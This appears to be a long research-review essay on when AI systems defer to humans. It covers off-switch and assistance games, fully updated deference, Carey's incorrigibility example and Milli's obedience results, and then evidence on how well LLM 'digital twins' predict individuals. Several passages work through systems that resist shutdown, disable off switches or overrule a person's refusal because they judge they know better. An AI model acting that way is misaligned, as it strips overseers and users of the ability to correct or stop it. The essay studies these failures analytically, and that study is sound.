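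People can also look more error-prone than they are. Ana might be unable to compare interesting work in one place with old friends in another. If the system makes her pick, she may pick one today and the other next month. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who has to choose between options she cannot rank will seem irrational to a robot that assumes she has a complete ranking. The paper proposes letting people answer that they cannot compare the options, and building systems that can use that answer. Without it, a system could treat a hard choice as evidence that Ana is bad at choosing, and take from her the decisions she finds most difficult.

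### Uncertainty as a condition for deferring

The 2016 model leaves out how the robot formed its beliefs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a first stage in which the person tells the robot some of her preferences. In their example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these comparisons, proposes a new recipe, and decides whether to make it, keep to the old one or let her choose.

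They find that deferring is always optimal if the person is rational and the robot is uncertain. If the person is rational and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is no worse than the alternatives. But if the person is *boundedly rational*, meaning that her limited judgement sometimes leads her to choose wrongly, deferring is never optimal for a robot without uncertainty. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to such a person, but it is not sufficient. In Ana's case, the system is still uncertain at *p* = 0.99 but has already stopped deferring. If messages carry a penalty, a robot without uncertainty should not defer even to a perfectly rational person.

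Benavoli and colleagues also criticise the 2017 analysis for modelling an irrational person as someone who tries to minimise her own utility, which they find artificial. The criticism makes little difference in Ana's case, because with only two options, choosing wrongly means choosing the worse one. It would matter more in a choice among many jobs, where a person who errs would probably take the second best rather than the worst. Their other complaint, that the robot in that analysis never learns anything about the person's preferences, is harder to answer.

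In 1,000 simulated games, the robot had 30 imperfect comparisons from which to estimate the person's tastes, using one of four methods. Three methods kept track of how uncertain the estimate was, and robots using them sometimes deferred. The fourth produced only a single best guess, as an ordinary neural network would, and the robot using it never deferred. That robot knew no more about the person's tastes than the others did, but it had no way to represent that it might be wrong.

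A system can therefore stop deferring because it is confident, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose that the system puts *p* at 0.99 in cases where it is right only 90% of the time, and that Ana does not err. It calculates that asking is worth 0.2 when it is really worth 2. If asking costs 0.5, the system does not ask, and loses 1.5 on average each time. The figures in Ana's case are sound only for a system whose stated confidence matches how often it is right.

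A designer might try to prevent this by making the system less confident than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested that in their model and found that it makes the robot more willing to wait. But the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. In Ana's case, a system that is right 99.9% of the time but acts as if it were right 90% of the time gives up 0.5 to get an answer worth 0.02. Someone may have good reasons to accept that loss, but the information her answer provides isn't one of them.

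### Facts that only one side has

Asking Ana can still be useful once the system has learned her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's preferences could still do something she knows to be disastrous, because she may know something about the world that it does not. The system might have an exact model of how Ana weighs salary against distance from her friends, and kind colleagues against a short commute. But if a former employee has told her that the new manager bullies his staff, the system could still be wrong about the job. *U* depends on both her preferences and the facts, and the system needs both before *p* can properly approach 1. A system that forecast her answer directly might avoid this problem, but only if its data reflected what she had heard.

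*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cases in which each side may have information that the other lacks. In its main example, an AI assistant has obtained code to delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. New code crashes the older system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the newer one, for a payoff of −1.

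If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code would lose 1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would gain 2. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because she then knows that any code it asks about is new. The average payoff rises to 7/4. So a perfectly rational person is sometimes better off when an assistant that shares her goals does not ask her.

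Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything useful that the person knows, and that it can always defer if she knows everything useful that it knows. Neither has to know all the facts. The same results hold if one side can tell the other everything it has observed. Ana could explain all her reasons to the system, which would then no longer need her to decide, or the system could tell her everything it knows and leave the decision to her. If both can communicate fully, the two arrangements are equally good in the model.

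One might expect a person to get more say as she learns more, at least until she knows everything. Garber and colleagues show that this is false. In a variant of the example there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code, with these payoffs for running the code:

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | -5 |
| 1.1 | -2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

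If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for her to agree only on version 2.0. The average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she can also tell whether code B will crash, as it does on version 1.0, or succeed, as it does on version 1.1. Her decision about code B is therefore more valuable, but only if she knows that the code is B. The assistant's best plan is now to run code A without asking, so that she knows any question is about code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, even though the assistant asks her less often.

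Garber and colleagues find that giving her more information can reduce the assistant's deference even when she infers nothing from the assistant's question. They do not know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Their model also assumes a single round, answers that take no time or effort, and a person who never makes mistakes. In Ana's case, it implies that helping her understand her options better will not necessarily give the system more reason to let her choose among them.

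## Checking whether the controller can learn the same thing without deferring

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their model. If the robot has another source of information, it may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from that source, and then decide whether to act.

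A system managing Ana's affairs would have several sources of information besides her choice. It could ask for her opinion and still make the decision itself. It could look at which jobs she has taken and refused before, or read what she writes to her friends about moving. It could also run a simulation of her and present it with the offer. The system has an informational reason to defer only if it would learn something from Ana's choice that these sources leave out.

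Suppose again that the system is 90% confident that she would welcome the move. It expects 7 if it accepts for her and 9 if it defers and she never errs. Now suppose that her messages point to the right answer 99% of the time, whichever answer that is. If the system follows the messages, it expects

0.891 × 10 − 0.001 × 20 = 8.89,

so her actual decision would add only 0.11. If asking her costs 0.5 and reading the messages costs 0.1, the system does best to read first and ask only when the messages suggest a refusal. That happens about 11% of the time, and in those cases there is still a chance of about 8% that she would welcome the job. The rest of the time, the system accepts for her.

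Records have a limit that Hayek's planner also faced. Ana's past refusals show what she wants only if she was free to accept.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Stuart Russell, who helped design the off-switch game, wants AI systems to pursue people's preferences while starting out uncertain what those are. Researchers call this an *assistance game*, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that the uncertainty would not keep such a system willing to let people stop it. MIRI calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, explains the objection and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

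Suppose Ana most wants either money, interesting work, or time with her friends, and the system gives each a probability of one third. If it plans her life around the right one, the result is worth 10 to her, and if it picks a wrong one, 0. Ana plans less skilfully, but she chooses according to what she wants, so a life she plans herself is worth 6 in all three cases.

| What the system does | Expected value |
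|---|---|
| Acts on one account | 3.3 |
| Divides its efforts equally among all three | 3.3 |
| Leaves the decisions to Ana | 6 |
| Watches her first, then acts on the account that her choices reveal | 10, minus the cost of watching |

If the system had only the first three options, it would defer to Ana even though it plans better than she does. If it started to plan around money and she objected, it could rule that account out. But acting on one of the other two would be worth only 5, so it would still do better to leave the decisions to her. With more accounts to choose from, guessing would be worth less, and the system would have more reason to defer.

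The fourth option removes that case. If watching lowers the value by 1, the option is worth 9. After watching, the system chooses between a life worth 10 that it plans and one worth 6 that she plans.

The system also has a reason to keep control before it has learned anything. If Ana tries to switch it off on the first day, it can compare the 6 she would get by planning her own life with the 9 it expects from watching and then taking over. It therefore expects that letting her switch it off would lose 3, although it doesn't yet know what she wants. Yudkowsky argues in the exchange that a system that foresees having all the available evidence will defend itself now. He adds that it doesn't have to become certain first, because it stops investigating when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth the effort of gathering it.

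A designer can't avoid the problem by building a system that expects to learn nothing from watching Ana. The system defers to her because her choices follow what she wants, so anyone who watches those choices can learn what she wants. If her choices didn't follow what she wants, the system would gain nothing by leaving them to her. The problem is smaller for aims that she will discover only by choosing, because until she chooses there is nothing to watch.

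Russell replies that watching is itself an action, and the system may not know whether people would allow it. He sees no problem with watching that is certain to be harmless, but if it uses scarce resources or gets in people's way, the system has a reason to ask permission. Ana might mind very much that a system reads her messages, and the job offer might lapse while it watches. In the table, if watching makes her worse off by more than 4, the system should leave the decisions to her. This is a good reply, but it depends on the system judging that loss correctly, which is one more thing it has to know about her.

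A similar problem arises even without another source of information if the system has many decisions to make. In an example from the online essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a system and a person interact for 100 rounds. The system proposes an action, and the person tells it to switch itself off. It learns that she dislikes that action, but it has 99 rounds left to find one she likes, so it stays on. Likewise, if Ana turned down a job and told the system to stop looking for others, it would treat her answer as information about that job and keep looking.

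The essay suggests giving the person a third answer, "wait", for when she rejects one proposal but might want another. A system that assumes she never makes mistakes then has no reason to ignore "off", but one that assumes she sometimes says it by mistake may still ignore her. The essay also points out that the disobedient systems in its examples usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person refused.

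### If the system learns the right preferences

People may lose nothing in outcomes if the system stops deferring once it has correctly learned what they want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examine this case. At each step in their model, a person orders a robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot does not know her preferences but can learn about them from her orders. Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as

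Δ = E[R(the robot's action) − R(the action she ordered)],

where R is the value of an action to her. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of a person can expect to serve her at least as well as one that always obeys, provided it acts on the average of its beliefs about her preferences. Always obeying is the best policy only if she is perfectly rational. As the robot learns her preferences, it obeys her less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. In the paper's simulations, robots eventually gained more by disobeying people who made more mistakes, but they took longer to do so because those people's orders were poorer evidence of their preferences.

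*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which a system that knows a person's preferences will obey an order to shut down. One condition is that she never gives the order when she would be better off if the system continued. Such a system obeys her because she never asks for anything it would have decided against. If Ana ordered the system to stop because she had misread a contract, this result would not guarantee that it would obey.

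### If the system's assumptions are wrong

Milli and colleagues also gave their robots wrong assumptions about the person. Their model describes each action by a list of features, and her preferences are the weights she puts on them. Robots whose list left out features she cared about obeyed her less than they should have, and sometimes did worse for her than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually learned the right preferences.

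Ana's job offer can show why missing features cause disobedience. Suppose the system compares three jobs only by salary and commute length. The second job is better than the first on both, and the third is better than the second by the same amounts. No weighting of salary and commute makes the second job the single best choice. If Ana picks it because it is near her friends, the system can only interpret her choice as a mistake. If the system also considered distance from friends, it could explain her choice as a preference.

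*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can have the same effect. In its example, a system can take a safe option, worth 1 to everybody, or a risky one, worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. The system does not know which half a given person belongs to. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the system counts the −50 as +54.

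Suppose the person would lose 50 from the risky option and orders the safe one. A system without the error infers that the risky option would hurt her, and obeys. A system with the error calculates that the risky option is better for everybody, so it can explain her order only as a random mistake. Carey's systems model people as choosing at random less than 1% of the time, equally often in both halves of the population. Her order therefore does not change the faulty system's beliefs, and repeating it would not help.

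Half of people would lose 50 and a tenth of systems have the error, so both are true in 5% of cases. These cases lower the average result by 2.5. Even if the person gives the best possible orders, the average is about −1.05, so she would be better off without the system.

Carey then lets her order a shutdown, which is worth 0. This does not help either, because the faulty system expects at least 2 from carrying on. But if designers hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order, she can order the safe option and then shut the system down if it does anything else. That policy has an average value of 0.9.

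Hard-coding works in this example only if the system cannot avoid the moment when she could stop it. If there is another route to the risky option, the faulty system takes it. Carey considers rewarding the system for accepting shutdown, but if the reward is large, even a system without the error shuts itself down and is useless. If the reward exactly matches what the system would have expected from continuing, it will avoid the button for any slight benefit. He concludes that designers should look for a small shutdown module whose code they can verify and which works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead proposes making deference a separate goal that outranks the system's task.

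One commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that a learning system mostly remains correctable when people are irrational, as long as it knows exactly how they are irrational. The commenter attributes the trouble to a wrong model of that irrationality or a wrong range of possible values. A co-author replies that eliminating such errors seems impossible without fully simulating human minds.

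### Detecting a wrong model

A system might notice that its model of a person is wrong if it fails to predict what she does. Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot always obeys. Afterwards, it checks how often its model would have led it to do what she ordered. If that is often enough, it starts acting on its own estimate of her preferences. Otherwise, it keeps obeying. In a simulation with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when its model was missing features, and no worse when the model had them all.

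Carey describes an error that this check cannot detect. Suppose Ana can work a day shift or a night shift each week, and the system records both as "works a shift". She always chooses days, so the system is right every week when it predicts that she will work a shift. When the trial ends, it starts booking shifts for her, and books nights. Its correct predictions did not reveal the problem because it never recorded whether she worked days or nights, which was the difference that mattered to her.

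A trial period can therefore show that a model is wrong, but not that it is right. It also tests the model only on the cases it includes. A system that has watched Ana choose her lunch for a year has hardly tested its model of how she would feel about leaving her friends.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) overstates the disagreement between Milli and Carey over whether it is good that such systems may ignore a shutdown order from someone who seems likely to choose badly. Milli and colleagues want robots to decide for themselves in the long run, but say it is crucial for them to err on the side of obedience in the meantime, because the robots' models of people will almost certainly contain errors.

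### Whether the problem defeats the uncertainty approach

The blog post on fully updated deference describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour, so it learns the colour and then gets rid of the humans. Russell objects that this happens only if the AI's starting beliefs rule out every goal except paperclips. An AI that gave some chance to people's real preferences being the correct goal could learn about them.

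A stronger version of this objection holds that deference is not a separate problem. Suppose the system considers people's true preferences possible, and refuses to let people stop it because it expects to do better for them than they would do themselves. If it is right, they are better off by their own standards. If it is wrong, it has a mistaken belief, and a more capable system should make fewer mistakes. On this view, designers need to give the system suitable starting beliefs and keep those beliefs accurate, which may be hard if competition favours systems that act effectively over systems that judge their own uncertainty well.

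The reply is that uncertainty makes a system willing to accept correction only while the uncertainty lasts. Designers therefore still need a learning method that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers think such a method is extremely hard to find, and had hoped that a correctable system would let them do without one. Uncertainty might still help temporarily if systems remain far from having learned all they can. Yudkowsky goes further. He expects that any learning rule people can now write down would settle far from human values, and that even a perfect rule would produce a system that does what people want but does not let them switch it off.

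The reply is stronger on this point, because including the truth among the possibilities is not enough. As Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies, more behavioural data cannot separate two accounts of Ana that predict the same behaviour. Suppose that the system starts out 80% confident that Ana refuses jobs through fear of change and 20% confident that she is happy where she is. Both accounts predict that she will refuse every offer. After a hundred refusals, the system is still 80% confident that she is afraid, and it calculates that accepting a job for her is worth

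0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

The controller overrules her even though it assigned the truth a reasonable probability, used all the evidence correctly and never became certain. Other kinds of evidence, such as how people fare after moving, might help, but someone has to decide how that evidence bears on what is good for her.

Russell also argues that small errors would not matter much. If an AI pursued goals that were 0.1% different from people's own, he says, people would get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, which is probably far more than they would get by their own efforts. This is right, or nearly so, if the difference is small for every possible outcome. If the value the AI assigns to each life Ana could lead is within ε of the true value, the life it rates highest is at most 2ε worse for her than the best one.

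But a model can also be nearly right because it includes 999 of the thousand things that matter to her. A system that pursues only those might give up the last one entirely whenever that helped with the others. If the missing item is her friendships, she may lose far more than 0.1% of what she values. Milli's results on missing features suggest that this kind of error deserves more attention than a small error in the weights.

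### What a refusal can still tell the system

Suppose that the system predicts that Ana will accept an offer, with only a 0.1% chance that she will refuse by mistake. She refuses. If it allows a 1% chance that its model of her is wrong in some way, and thinks that a refusal would then be as likely as not, the probability that the model is wrong rises to

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83.

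If the system gives even a 1% chance that its model of a person is wrong, a single refusal from her is good evidence that it should stop relying on the model. But if it gives no chance to the model being wrong, that probability stays at zero after she refuses, and the system treats her refusal as a slip.

The 1% has to cover errors that nobody has described, because the system could correct any error it had identified. It also has to persist through a long run of successful predictions, which would normally push it towards zero. Carey's example of the two shifts suggests that it should not reach zero, since a model can predict perfectly and still leave out what matters.

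An unexpected refusal might also mean that Ana has learned something about the job, such as how the manager treats his staff. The system could ask for her reasons before assuming that it has misjudged her. If it accepts the job for her without asking, it gets neither warning until she finds out and protests.

A refusal that the system predicted with certainty gives it no new information. If it has already attributed Ana's refusals to timidity, another refusal fits that explanation, and so does a predicted complaint that the system never listens. The informational reason for letting people choose therefore gives the least protection to people whose objections the system expects and has already explained as error.

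## Measuring how well individuals can be predicted today

So far, the system's confidence in what Ana wants has been assumed to be 90%, 99% or 99.9%. Much of the recent evidence on how close real systems get to such figures comes from studies of *digital twins*. A digital twin is a language model that is given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would.

### How researchers build and score a twin

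Researchers usually build a twin by placing a person's answers to a long survey, or the transcript of an interview, in a model's prompt, with no further training. They then ask the model a new question and compare its answer with the person's.

Park and colleagues did this in 2024 for 1,052 people, using two-hour interviews. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports that these agents reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then introduced Twin-2K-500, a dataset of answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The twins built from it answered held-out questions with about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which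 people repeated their own answers.

The 72% in the Twin-2K-500 work is *accuracy*, which measures how close the twin's answers are to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale's range, so its accuracy is 0.833. The 88% is *relative accuracy*, which divides the twin's accuracy by people's accuracy in repeating their own earlier answers. People in Twin-2K-500 repeated their answers with about 82% accuracy, and 72 is 88% of 82.

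Researchers also calculate the *correlation across people*, which measures, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 means the twins' answers rise exactly in line with people's, and 0 means the twins' answers give no information about who answered high or low.

### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

A twin can be accurate without containing any information about the person. If most people answer close to 5 on some question, a model that answers 5 for everybody will rarely miss by much, but its answers don't distinguish one person from another. Relative accuracy has the same weakness, since it only divides accuracy by another number. Ahn and colleagues suggest imagining the twins' answers to a question shuffled so that each person gets somebody else's. The average and spread of the answers stay the same, but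 the predictions become useless for any particular person.

Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) describes two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Digital twins given only their backgrounds might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Twins given more detail might answer 3 and 5, which still misses each by one point but correctly shows which person feels less in control.

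Some studies instead calculate the correlation across questions for one person, which usually gives a much higher figure. Some statements get more agreement than others from almost everyone, so a twin can score well on this measure by giving the typical answer to each question.

For a controller, the correlation across people matters most. Suppose nine in ten people like Ana would accept the job. A group forecast that they will all accept is right 90% of the time. A twin of Ana is useful to the controller only if it helps show whether she is among the one in ten who would decline.

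### The mega-study

Peng and 22 colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, published the largest test of this kind in *Science Advances*. They ran 19 new studies, on subjects such as politics, privacy and hiring by algorithm, with 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel. Each person's twin, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including how likely people were to apply for a particular job.

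The researchers also tested the model with less information about each person.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Predictions based on hundreds of a person's own answers were only 0.002 more accurate than predictions based on 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The answers did raise the correlation, but only to about 0.2. Peng and colleagues had committed in advance to measuring correlation. They added accuracy and the comparisons with simpler models afterwards, so those results are exploratory.

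Even random answers can earn a high relative score, which matters when reading the older scores. If people repeated their answers to these questions as consistently as they did in Twin-2K-500, random answers would earn a relative accuracy of about 77%, and the twins about 91%. The 77% baseline does not carry over directly to Park's 85%, which comes from other questions. Personal detail also helped more in Park's study. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that agents with interviews and surveys reached 86% of people's own consistency, against 74% for agents with demographics alone. Peng and colleagues point out that both earlier projects used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

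The twins in the mega-study also differed from one another less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 25% of the scale away from the answer of the person it represented, but only 13% away from the answer the model gave when it was given only that person's demographics. Even the average of all the twins' answers estimated the average human answer only about as well as asking ten people would.

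Some of the twins' errors were systematic. Twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people they modelled, and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A controller that used twins to find out whether people minded its methods would probably underestimate their objections. Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A controller would therefore learn more by asking everyone else, a difference that can't be seen in a single accuracy figure for the whole population.

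A correlation of 0.2 would do little for the system in Ana's case. Without a twin, it puts the probability that she would welcome the job at 0.9. Suppose that the twins of people like her also answer yes nine times in ten, and that their answers have a correlation of ρ with people's real ones. If Ana's twin answers yes, the probability becomes

0.9 + 0.1ρ,

and if it answers no, the probability becomes

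0.9 − 0.9ρ.

With ρ at 0.2, these come to 0.92 and 0.72. Both are above the two-thirds threshold for accepting, so a system that had to decide without her would accept regardless of the twin's answer. Only if ρ were above 0.75 could a yes from the twin raise the probability past 0.975, the point at which asking her is no longer worth a cost of 0.5.

But a group forecast could make the system confident enough to stop asking Ana, even without a digital twin of her. If 98 in 100 people like her would accept, the system can reach that confidence with no information specific to her. The two who would refuse would then get an outcome they didn't want. Poor individual prediction therefore protects Ana's choice only where people like her would choose differently from one another.

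### Whether people are too inconsistent to predict

Twins might do badly because people's answers are partly random, in which case no method could do much better. Ahn and colleagues tested this with the part of Twin-2K-500 in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They measured how far each person's answer was from the average answer to that question, then separated the part of this difference that appeared both times from the part that changed.

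About 61% of the variation in these deviations was stable. The twins accounted for about 5% of all the variation, so most of what they missed was stable. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. Only a small part came from some people answering a little higher than others on almost everything. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

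The twins did contain some information about individuals. In the data from the mega-study, they explained 4.4% of the variation in people's deviations, and this fell to almost nothing when Ahn and colleagues matched each twin with the wrong person. But in all four datasets they examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins. Earlier studies were unlikely to reveal this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used such predictions. Only six compared them with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those six checked whether the average answer would have done better.

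The twins' errors come partly from the method. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the same personal records. It explained 15% of the variation in people's deviations in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the twins did. But the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the question it was predicting. A controller would not have such answers for the rare choices that concerned Hayek.

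Better prediction is therefore possible in principle, and today's low correlations are weak evidence that Ana will stay hard to predict. The remaining 39% of the variation is harder to interpret. Ana's answer may change from one month to the next because her situation has changed, in which case asking her again gives the system information it could not have predicted from her earlier answers. Her answer may also change because she was tired or clicked carelessly. The system cannot predict such a slip, but the answer is also weaker evidence of what she wants.

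### When twins could take the place of asking people

Wang and colleagues ask how many human answers researchers could replace with answers from twins. They call a set of twins *statistically substitutable* for the missing people if using the twins lets researchers estimate a human quantity, such as an average, without introducing bias and at least as precisely as if they had asked everyone. This is the relevant test for a controller that sets one policy for many people and needs to predict their average response.

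The condition can be derived in a few steps. Suppose that a full study would ask *N* people and that their answers have variance σ². The average of their answers then has variance σ²/*N*. Now suppose that researchers ask only *n* people but have twins' answers for an unlimited number of others. Let ρ be the correlation between the twins' answers and people's. The twins allow the researchers to average away the share ρ² of the variation, so the variance of their estimate is

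(1 − ρ²)σ²/*n*.

This is as small as σ²/*N* only if

ρ² ≥ 1 − *n*/*N*.

With a limited number of twins, the squared correlation ρ² must be strictly greater than the right-hand side, which is the share of people who are not asked.

| Share of people left unasked | Correlation must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.995 |

Wang and colleagues applied this condition to 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. In each, different people saw different versions of a question, and the goal was to estimate the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers only among people who saw the same version, because a change in wording that shifted both sets of answers could otherwise have raised the correlation even if the twins couldn't tell individuals apart. The median correlation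 was 0.028, which would let researchers skip fewer than one person in a thousand. The highest was 0.260, enough to skip at most 7 in 100.

In the framing experiment, people chose between a safe and a risky option, described either as gains or as losses. The change in wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But among people who read the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins gave practically no information about which of them would take the risk. The twins distinguished individuals best in another experiment, where the correlation was 0.260, but there they got the direction of the average effect wrong.

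Wang and colleagues also hid a tenth of the human answers and checked whether the twins could make up for the loss. They repeated this 500 times for each experiment at its actual size, and the twins never made up for the missing answers.

Ahn's result on consistency also limits how many people a better twin could replace. If 39% of the variation in people's answers is unpredictable, a perfect model of the stable part would have a squared correlation of about 0.61. It could replace half the people in a typical study, but not 90%. This limit is rough because some questions get much more consistent answers than others.

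Replacing people in a survey is also easier than replacing Ana in her own decision, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average but not in a prediction about one person. Even with the best linear correction, the typical error in predicting one person's answer is √(1 − ρ²) times the error from guessing the average for everyone. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.95, enough to replace nine survey respondents in ten, the error is still 31% of what guessing the average would give. At the mega-study's average correlation of 0.197, it is 98%.

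### Newer models and other kinds of data

Newer language models have so far improved group forecasts more than individual ones. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. Ahn and colleagues found that neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-4.1 at predicting people's deviations in the mega-study.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on predicting how American Democrats and Republicans had rated each other and how they guessed the other side would rate them. The task should have suited the model because a person's party was directly relevant to the answers. Compared with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 roughly halved the error in the group results, but the average correlation with individuals rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. Between two versions of the Chinese model Qwen, that correlation fell slightly. Later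 models may do better.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compared several open models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Their accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%, so the best only matched the original twins, and most correlations across people were below 0.30. The newer DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known biases in human judgement, while the other models reproduced five to seven.

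In a scenario about vaccination, about 45% of people typically refuse. Zhang and Ma report that refusal rates for five models' twins ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. A controller that relied on those twins to find out who would object would have missed most of the refusals.

CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ* (2026) reports on St Petersburg State University models built from interviews with 645 people. The models predicted religiosity and extraversion relatively well, but did worse on hidden anxiety and ideas of justice, and tended to portray people as kinder and more honest than they were. More data about a person did not always improve the predictions. For some traits, a shorter, more relevant extract worked better than a longer one. Zhang and Ma similarly found that answers closely related to a personality trait predicted it nearly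 as well as the full record.

*Fine-tuning*, which adjusts the model itself using people's answers, can make twins look more realistic without making them better at prediction. In the mega-study data, Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the twins then recovered less than half as much of the question-specific variation between people as before. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) shows that low average errors can also be misleading. On personality questionnaires, models often had low average errors even though their predictions for each person stayed close to what they would predict for anybody, although GPT-4 did better on some traits.

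A system that manages someone's affairs would have records of her behaviour as well as her survey answers. Such records can improve prediction, as they did for the chess programs that learn one player's style, though the gain over a group model was modest. Wang and colleagues cite work in which training on observed behaviour improved prediction of later actions. They also cite Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments, which improved prediction for new participants. But Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when built on Centaur than on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur is based on an older model or because of the format of the questions.

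People's own earlier answers predicted their later ones much better than the twins did, so behavioural records would probably help most with choices that a person makes repeatedly.

### Rare, high-stakes and new choices

The twin studies mostly compare answers to surveys and experiments, where a participant loses little by answering carelessly. They do not test whether a twin can predict if someone will actually move to another city, leave a marriage or refuse an operation. When more is at stake, people may be easier to predict because they think harder and make fewer slips, or harder to predict because they have rarely faced such a choice and may not know themselves what they will do.

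Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar questions are harder. The twins in the mega-study strongly favored the default option in a famous experiment, but not in an unpublished one. A model's training data may include the famous experiment and its result, so success there is poor evidence of how the model would do with a new question. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which twins had to predict how new people would respond to new products. But the test still used the same pricing task, and the paper claims no success beyond it.

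Accuracy and correlation also leave out calibration, which the system needs to decide when to ask. A twin that was right 75% of the time could still be useful if the system could identify which predictions were likely to be right and ask Ana only about the rest. A retest after about four weeks doesn't measure how people change over years.

A system could be very accurate overall and still predict the most important decisions badly. Suppose it predicts 1,000 of Ana's decisions in a year, of which 998 are routine and two could change her life. If it gets every routine decision right and does no better than a coin toss on the other two, it will still be right about 99.9% of the time.

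## Deciding whether a person could be predicted or simulated perfectly

Today's digital twins predict individuals poorly, but much of what they fail to predict is stable from one month to the next, so better methods could capture it. Even with better methods, a controller might be unable to measure people precisely enough or to calculate what they will do before they do it, or predicting them might take more effort than asking them.

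### Sensitivity to small differences

In some systems, a tiny initial difference grows until it changes what follows. *AI Needs Us?*, an online essay about why an AI might keep humans alive, uses billiard balls as an example. According to a calculation it cites, predicting the ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and by the 56th, for every particle in the universe. If Ana's brain magnifies small differences in this way, no controller could predict every thought she has.

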